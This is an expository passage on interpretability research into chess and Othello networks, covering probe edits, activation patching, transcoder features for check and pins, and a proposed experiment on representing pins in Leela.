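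The fall in the other column shows that the edit did more than this. 92.0% of moves were legal with the piece removed but only 85.4% were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only with the piece removed. These include moves onto the square the piece had occupied, so the network was treating that square as empty.

The edit was also imprecise. In Karvonen's example, erasing a pawn on c2 made the positions of the other pawns less distinct. Choosing the best $\alpha$ for each position raised the success rate to about 98%, but this meant trying different values until the moves were legal, so that figure is an upper limit and not the result of a fair test.

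Karvonen reports one rate for all moves and doesn't separate those affected by check or pins. His choice of pieces also makes pins rare, because a piece that can legally leave its line isn't in an absolute pin, so erasing it doesn't normally expose the king. Erasing the bishop in the worked position would be more informative. It would open the e-file, and the network should then stop predicting Ke2, which moves a different piece to a square that had been safe.

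### Do chess models use the board that probes find?

Balogh and Jelasity found little sign that their chess models use the board that a probe reads. If the models did, an attack that misleads the probe should cause many illegal moves. Their attack succeeded in 54% of games against a model trained on ten million random games, while an attacker that played random moves succeeded in 67%.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where the model may have already finished using the board to choose a move. When Karvonen also edited his smaller network one layer at a time, the success rate was 85.5% at the fifth of its eight layers but only 42.5% at the last, about the same as with no edit. This is consistent with the network representing the board in its middle layers and using it soon afterwards.

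A possible objection to edits in general is that the added direction might act directly on the output without passing through the network's calculations. If so, editing the last layer should have worked at least as well as editing the middle ones, but it worked less well. However, the studies used different models and notations, so repeating Balogh and Jelasity's attack with probes on the middle layers would be a better way to settle the disagreement.

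A network can also have an ability that it doesn't normally use. When games began with 20 random moves, Karvonen's larger network scored only 16.7% against a weak version of Stockfish. A probe classified nearly all of them as games between weak players. Adding a direction associated with strong players raised the score to 43.2%. The network had apparently been predicting weak moves because the random opening made weak players seem likely.

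### Looking ahead in Leela

The experiments on Leela use a different kind of edit, activation patching. The researcher runs the network on two similar positions, copies the activations for one square at one layer from the second run into the first, and measures the effect on the chosen move. This doesn't require a probe or a direction, and the copied activations come from an actual run of the network.

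In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues applied this method to about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each puzzle has a single best line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second. Patching the square where the third move lands, at the tenth layer, cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's target and the square that differed between the two positions, had an average effect of only 0.55.

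The researchers also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares, whose patterns resemble the moves of particular pieces: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was by a rook, they blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. Across all three kinds of piece, blocking the matching heads in this way cut the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

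Leela seems to use the same heads to work out what a rook attacks now and what it would attack after a future move. This matters for pins because deciding whether a pinned piece can leave its line also involves a position that isn't on the board yet. Applying the same knowledge in both settings is some evidence of compositional grasp. It is weaker evidence that Leela learned how rooks move, because its input includes, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move.

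The puzzles were also specially selected. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* later extended the work to lines of up to seven moves and to positions with several lines to consider.

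### A correct answer that the network discards

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Elias Sandmann and colleagues, identifies the move that Leela would play if its calculation stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the last, so Leela played a different move. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles, and collected 8,648 that met conditions similar to those in the earlier study.

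Look-ahead still worked in these positions. The square of the third move had the same unusually large influence, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles Leela solved. The value output was also higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the chosen one in 97% of cases. Two parts of the network therefore gave conflicting results, although both receive the same activations from the main layers.

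Most of the discarded moves were sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues measured how the moves favoured at each layer would change Stockfish's scores for king safety and threats. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. The researchers then edited the activations near the end of the network along a direction that reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

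The edit clearly affected the choice of move, but it may have done more than remove an obstacle. With the edit, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general test puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. The correct move in most forgotten puzzles is a check or a capture, so a general push towards aggressive moves would help even where the network hadn't found the answer. On the full general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 more puzzles but got 129 wrong that it had solved before, which shows that the edit wasn't only restoring correct answers.

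A tendency to capture pawns that give check could override a network's detection of the pin in the same way. Reading the score for Bxf2 after each layer would help distinguish this from a failure to detect the pin.

### What can go wrong with an edit

An edit can produce activations that no real position would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across many methods, and that it can be harmless or serious depending on how the network responds to them. If Bxf2 became likely after such an edit, the network might be responding to the removal of the pin or malfunctioning. Patching reduces this problem without eliminating it, because the copied activations are normal for their square but may not fit with those on the other squares.

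A linear edit can remove too little of a concept, as may have happened in Lovering and Pavlick's causal test on images. Later layers may also undo the edit, as they did in Othello-GPT. So a network may use a concept even if editing it has no effect.

### Removing the pin from the worked position

None of these experiments edits a network's representation of a pin, but their methods could be combined to do so. In the example position, a black pawn on f2 gives check to White's king on e1, and a black rook on e8 pins White's bishop on e3. Removing the pin from the network's representation should make the network likely to play Bxf2 without affecting how it represents the check.

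The version of Leela that takes only the current board would be convenient, because each square has its own activations. The researcher would have to read the raw scores before the mask removes illegal moves. Before the experiment, they would compare the raw score for Bxf2 in this position with its score when the rook stands on a8. If it isn't much higher with the rook on a8, the score doesn't reflect the pin and the experiment can't work on this network. A chess language model would then be a better choice because it has no mask, though each position would need a complete legal game leading to it.

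The next step would be to find a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1 that separates pinned pieces from unpinned ones. The positions used to find it should include pinned knights and rooks but no pinned bishops and no checks. If the direction still works on the bishop in the worked position, that would also be evidence of compositional grasp. To keep the activations for e3 close to their normal range, the edit could replace their value along $\mathbf{d}$ with $m$, the average for unpinned pieces:

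$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{z} - m)\,\mathbf{d}.$$

The rules then predict which outputs should change.

| Measurement | Before the edit | After removing only the pin |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Bxf2 | low | high |
| Scores for other bishop moves, such as Bd4 | low | still low, because they don't answer the check |
| Scores for the king's five legal moves, relative to one another | varied | about the same |
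| Probe for check | yes | yes |
| Probe for a rook on e8 | yes | yes |

The second row is the most useful control. If Bd4 became as likely as Bxf2, the edit would have freed the bishop without the check affecting the network's choice of move. If only Bxf2 became more likely, the network would be applying both concepts, since the bishop may now leave the file but White must still answer the check.

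To measure the size of the effect, let $s$ be the score for Bxf2 minus the score for Kxf2, which is legal in all versions. One can then compare the edit with actually moving the rook:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{e8}}}{s_{\text{a8}} - s_{\text{e8}}}.$$

An $R$ of 0 means the edit did nothing, and an $R$ of 1 means it had the same effect as moving the rook to a8. Edits along random directions, of the same size, should give values near 0. The experiment would need several hundred positions of this type, with different pieces and squares, because a single position could give a high $R$ by chance.

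If $R$ stayed near 0, the network might still account for the pin by using the positions of the rook, bishop and king to work out that Bxf2 is illegal, without using a separate signal for "pinned". A second edit would test this by changing the rook instead. The researcher would replace the early activations for a8 and e8 with those from the version with the rook on a8, then run the remaining layers. In later layers, the pin probe should now output "no", while the check probe should still output "yes". Bxf2 should also become likely. If the move probabilities changed but the pin probe's output didn't, the network would be evaluating the capture without the information that the probe reads.

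## Tracing how a network computes related concepts

An edit can show that a network uses a concept, but not how the network computes it. For example, a chess network could use both check and pins to choose its moves but compute them separately. To find out whether related concepts share calculations, researchers have to trace the network's computation from the pieces on the board to the choice of move. They have begun to do this for Othello and chess.

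### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, the network whose internal representation of the board Li and colleagues edited, has to work out the state of the board from a list of moves and then find the legal next moves. Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 concluded that it does both with many separate rules, most of which apply only to particular squares.

Under one rule, if a player moves to a4 when b4 and c4 already have discs on them, the network shifts its representation of b4, c4 and d4 towards the opponent's colour. This rule only roughly predicts the colours of those discs, and later layers have to correct the representation when it is wrong. Probes at successive layers show similar revisions elsewhere, where the network's estimate for a square rises and falls before it settles.

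The rules for legal moves are more exact. They respond to patterns, the lines of discs that make a particular move legal. A move in a corner has 18 patterns, because three lines of seven squares run from the corner and each can have one to six opposing discs before the player's own. The whole board has 1,036 patterns.

The researchers looked for neurons, the individual units in a layer, that are active only when certain patterns are on the board. A neuron's precision is how often one of its patterns is present when the neuron is active, and its recall is how often the neuron is active when one of its patterns is present. On a score that combines the two, 610 neurons got above 0.99 out of 1. Neurons this accurate in three of the later layers covered 75% of all the patterns.

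Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15%. The researchers suspect that the last layer evens out the probabilities, because the network trained on random games in which every legal move was equally likely. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely legal early in a game. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has a more general algorithm.

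### When a list of rules is enough

A complete list of the 1,036 patterns would give the right answer on every Othello board, so a network can play legally without any more general rule. The list would also explain why the board edits described earlier worked even on boards that can't arise in play.

A similar list is possible for pins in chess. If there are $L$ squares between the king and the edge of the board in some direction, including the one at the edge, there are $L(L-1)/2$ ways to place the pinned piece and the attacker. Adding these up for every king square and every direction gives

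$$\sum \frac{L(L-1)}{2} = 1{,}792 + 784 = 2{,}576,$$

where the first number is for ranks and files and the second for diagonals. A large network could plausibly learn all of these separately, so even perfect handling of pins wouldn't prove that it had a general rule.

People discussing the Othello result online disagreed about whether the network could have used a more general algorithm. A person would update the board after each move, which can take up to 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Once it has worked out the board after one move, the same layers can't use that result to update the board for the next. The network therefore has to combine partial results. Even a general rule for legal moves would have to run separately for every square, so it might take no less computation than a list.

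Another participant questioned whether a collection of local rules differs from an algorithm. A short program that checks for legal moves in a loop becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If the computer ran them all at once, an observer would see a mass of apparently unrelated checks. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate all the rules. Comparing the rules for different squares could help answer this. If they are shifted copies of one another, with the same mistakes, a common description is plausible. If each has its own mistakes, the network probably learned them separately.

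Other participants suggested training smaller networks, which might not have room for a long list, or giving a network the board directly, so that it would not have to reconstruct the position from the moves.

A network that relies on a list of rules may grasp the concept in some senses but not others. If the list is complete and accurate, the network's judgements would be consistent, so it could pass tests of relational grasp. It would probably fail a test of compositional grasp that left one pattern out of training, because the other rules don't imply that the missing pattern makes a move legal. It would also lack the compact mechanism that Beckmann and Queloz require for principled understanding.

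The chess transformers Leela and Maia-3 have an advantage over Othello-GPT because they apply the same weights to every square's activations. A rule learned on one part of the board can therefore work on another, and any local rules in these networks might be specific to kinds of piece rather than to squares. Othello-GPT has separate activations for each move in the game, not for each square.

### Splitting activations into features

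Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated properties. Networks seem to represent more properties than they have neurons, by giving each property a direction that involves many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions without labels. It is a small network that takes in the activations $\mathbf{h}$, converts them into a much longer list of features $\mathbf{f}$, and then tries to reconstruct the original activations from that list. In its simplest form, as Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, describes it,

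$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_d\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one recognisable property. They look at the positions where a feature is most active and try to name what those positions have in common.

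One of Poupart's features from Leela seems to represent rook threats. In one position it marks a square from which a rook could give check, and in another it relates to a rook capturing a knight. A feature that covered both would be a good candidate for a shared component of check and other attacks. But Poupart hand-picked the feature, and both positions are among the 16 where it was most active.

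A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts the output of one step of the network from that step's input. Its features therefore describe part of the calculation as well as the information present at one point. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which passes information between squares, and an MLP step, which processes each square separately. Ordinary transcoders cover only the MLP step, which is a serious limitation for studying check and pins because both depend on pieces on different squares.

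In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) filled this gap with a second tool, which analyzes the attention step. Each of its features passes a single number to a square and shows which other squares supplied it. Three chess players rated how consistently features and neurons responded to one thing, on a scale of 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05.

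To trace how features are connected, Lin and colleagues use the same kind of edit as in the last section. They subtract one feature's contribution from the activations, let the network continue its calculation, and measure how much the probability of a chosen move changes. They keep the features with the largest effects, 200 in their main example. They then remove each one in turn and link it to any later feature whose activation changes by more than 10%. The links form a map of the features that contributed to the move.

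### Tracing a checkmate in Leela

Lin and colleagues applied this method to BT4, a 15-layer Leela transformer. Each step of each layer has 16,384 features, with at most 30 active on any square. The replacement steps approximate the original ones with an average error of up to 30% of the size of the original output, so the maps leave out some of the calculation.

In the main example, White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The bishop on d3 protects the queen there, so Black's king can't capture it. Black's rook on f7 can't either, because Black's knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture.

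The researchers found three attention features, in different layers, that pass information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Blocking this information lowered the probability of the checkmate to 23.4%. The three features' directions were very similar, with cosine similarities from 0.82 to 0.97, compared with an average of 0.17 for random features. BT4 therefore seems to use much the same representation of the bishop's control in several layers.

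Another feature marks the squares that the enemy rook covers along its rank, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. A feature that they interpret as "the knight blocks the rook's protection" and another for checks by the queen near the king both dropped to zero. A feature for checkmate by a queen or rook weakened by 31.5%.

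This is the study's best evidence that the network uses shared parts to compute related concepts, because changing which squares a rook covers affected blocking, check and checkmate in the expected ways. Here a piece blocks a rook's defence rather than a check, but both kinds of block involve a piece standing on a line. But the result comes from one position, and copying any strong activation to h7 might disrupt the features there. Copying an unrelated feature of the same strength would test this.

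The explanation of why BT4 undervalues the checkmate is less convincing. Removing White's pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that without the pawn, BT4 treats White's queen as unprotected and favors moving it. But when they changed the relevant queen feature directly, the probability rose by 3.6 percentage points, so most of the effect must come through other routes.

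In other examples, the maps include features for a threat of checkmate that a check also prevents, a knight that can defend the threatened square, and a rook's checkmate that follows a knight sacrifice. These examples show that BT4 combines threats and defences in single decisions, though the features' labels depend on human interpretation.

The study also compared the 100 most influential features for BT4's two preferred moves in many positions. On average, the two moves shared about 7% of these features, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features. BT4 could still use the same concept of attack for both moves, because moves on different parts of the board require different information. The overlap rose to 13.7% when the two moves began on the same square.

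### Precise features with gaps

Lin and colleagues also tested some of their labels by writing a rule for each one and measuring how well the feature matched it. These are some of the results.

| What the feature seems to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat of checkmate by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
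| Taking an enemy pawn with check, or capturing the queen | 74.0% | 7.7% |
| A queen check from next to the enemy king | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| A possible check along a line by an enemy rook or queen | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A square of the same colour as the king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
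| The starting square of BT4's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Most of the check-related features are fairly precise but miss most of the cases their labels describe. BT4 may have no general concept of check and instead rely on many special cases, like Othello-GPT's patterns. Alternatively, the labels may be too broad, or the method may divide a general concept into narrow pieces.

The last two rows favour the second interpretation. Square colour is a simple property, yet the feature for it has a recall of only 8.6%. The starting square gives stronger evidence, because BT4's output scores each move by combining the activations of its starting and target squares, so BT4 must somehow mark the starting square of every move it plays. If one feature marks it in only 1.7% of cases, other features must mark it in the rest. The low recall of a feature for check is therefore weak evidence that BT4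 fails to detect the other checks.

BT4's play supports this. Without search, it solved 99.6% of 20,000 puzzles in which one move gives checkmate, although the feature for checkmate by a queen or rook detects only about three quarters of the squares where those pieces can give checkmate. BT4 must have other ways of finding most of the checkmates this feature misses.

Lin and colleagues attribute some of the low recall to feature splitting, in which one broad concept appears as several narrower features. Their labels may also be coarser than what the features respond to. For example, a feature for queen checks supported by a bishop would have low recall under a rule that covers all queen checks. Precision is moderate partly because a feature counts as active at just 10% of its maximum. Raising this threshold should improve precision but lower recall.

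The special-cases interpretation remains possible, because there may be no general concept of check from which the features split. One could compare the features' directions, as the researchers did for the bishop features. If the directions for checks by different pieces had a large component in common, that component might represent check in general. Training a transcoder with fewer features would show whether the narrow features merge. One could also measure the recall of all the check-related features together and sort the missed cases by which piece gives check.

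None of the six check-related features simply marks that the side to move is in check. Hammersborg and Strümke found that a probe could easily read whether the side to move is in check from another Leela network, but a probe can add up many narrow features, so their result is consistent with either a single general check feature or many narrow ones.

### Checks and pins in Maia-3

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found features for both checks and pins in Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two middle layers of an earlier version of the network. They labelled the first features from each layer by looking at the positions and squares where each feature was most active. Because the features are in arbitrary order, the labelled ones are roughly a random sample.

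Two of the 38 features described concern check directly. One responds to an enemy rook checking the player's king, and the other to squares from which the player's knight can give check. Another two concern pins. One responds to an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop, and the other to an enemy knight or bishop on the edge of the board pinned to a rook, which is a relative pin. All four involve particular kinds of piece. Six of the 38 features had no clear interpretation.

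If two in 38 is typical, about 430 of the 8,192 features concern pins. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50 to 1,450, but even the low end suggests pins are spread over dozens of features. As with BT4, this spread could come from how the network represents pins or from how the transcoder splits them. Monroe and colleagues don't report precision or recall, so the feature for a knight pinned by a bishop may also respond weakly to other pins. They call their interpretability results preliminary.

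### Looking for a shared path

Neither study traces a path from features for attacks to features for both check and pins. Lin and colleagues trace connections but don't identify a feature for pins. Monroe and colleagues identify features for both check and pins but don't trace what feeds into them. Their transcoder also leaves out the attention steps that combine information about the pieces.

Some parts of these networks may help compute both concepts. BT4's feature for possible checks along a line allows up to two pieces in the way, so it covers some positions with a pin. One is the worked position, where the rook on e8 could give check from e2 if the bishop on e3 were gone. The rook heads described in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* could also contribute to both. In Maia-3, one part of attention highlights important pieces and another highlights squares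 a rook's move away. In one example, the two together direct White's rook to a pinned black knight.

A direct test could use two versions of the worked position, both without the pawn on f2. In the first, the rook on e8 pins the bishop on e3. In the second, the bishop is also removed, so the rook gives check. A researcher could trace the signal for the pin in the first position and the signal for check in the second, then look for features that appear in both maps. Removing a shared feature for the rook's line should weaken both signals, as moving the rook to a8 would. The paths might share only their early part, because the rook's attack stops at the bishop, and recognising the pin requires information about the squares beyond it.

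### Whether a fork is the sum of its parts

The earlier experiment on knight forks in the smallest version of Maia-3 comes from the second of three forum posts by Litman. The posts are unreviewed and describe Litman's first interpretability project. The last post substantially revises the earlier conclusions.

Litman (2026), in *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, collected 500 forks that people played in online games. In each, the knight captured nothing, and the opponent couldn't immediately capture it. With the network set to imitate a very strong player, Litman read the forking move's score at 18 points in the calculation and recorded where it first rose above 2.5. The earlier figures for the sixth block's attention step, 92% for forks and about 70% for checks alone, therefore measure where the score crosses this threshold, which Litman calls somewhat arbitrary, and not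 how often the network recognises a fork.

The figure was about 18% for the network's second-best move in the original positions. Litman concluded that this step is not simply where the network selects good moves. The check-only moves support this, because only 172 of the 500 were the network's top-ranked move. But the second-best move could involve any piece, so the comparison with it changes the kind of piece as well as the tactic.

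The threshold also makes small differences look large. Suppose the sixth attention step adds 1.2 to the scores of two moves. A move that starts at 1.5 crosses the threshold, while one that starts at 1.0 does not, even though the step affected both equally. Comparing the sizes of the increases would be fairer.

For most of the network, the fork's score stayed close to the sum of its parts' scores. In chess, however, a fork is usually worth more than its parts. A queen attacked by a knight can normally move away, and a check alone may do the opponent no harm. But when the knight attacks the queen and gives check at the same time, it wins the queen, because the opponent has to answer the check first. A network that connects check with the need to respond should give the fork a higher score than the sum.

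The extra 1.5 at the end of the network multiplies the fork's odds by about 4.5 relative to any move whose score is unchanged. Litman is unsure whether this is significant and suggests it could come from a dedicated feature for forks. It could also come from combining the two threats with the rule that a player must answer a check. One test would be to place an enemy bishop where it can capture the knight in all four versions of the position. Capturing the knight would answer both threats at once, so the extra score should disappear if the network takes the possible replies into account.

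The final post, Litman's *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026), returns to the attention head that had seemed essential for forks. Removing it had lowered the scores of knight forks by almost 3 points on average. In 250 positions where a pawn forked the king and queen, removing it raised the score by only 0.10. Among other knight moves, the head supported those that made real threats and suppressed pointless ones. Litman now describes it as a head that evaluates knight moves.

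The 92% figure is thus better evidence of where the network evaluates knight moves than of where it recognises forks. When Litman removed each head one at a time on 300 pawn forks, no head had the dominant effect that one had for knight forks. The same tactic therefore seems to depend on different parts of the network when a different piece carries it out. A shared representation of the double threat could still exist elsewhere, but finding it would require tracing what the two kinds of fork have in common.
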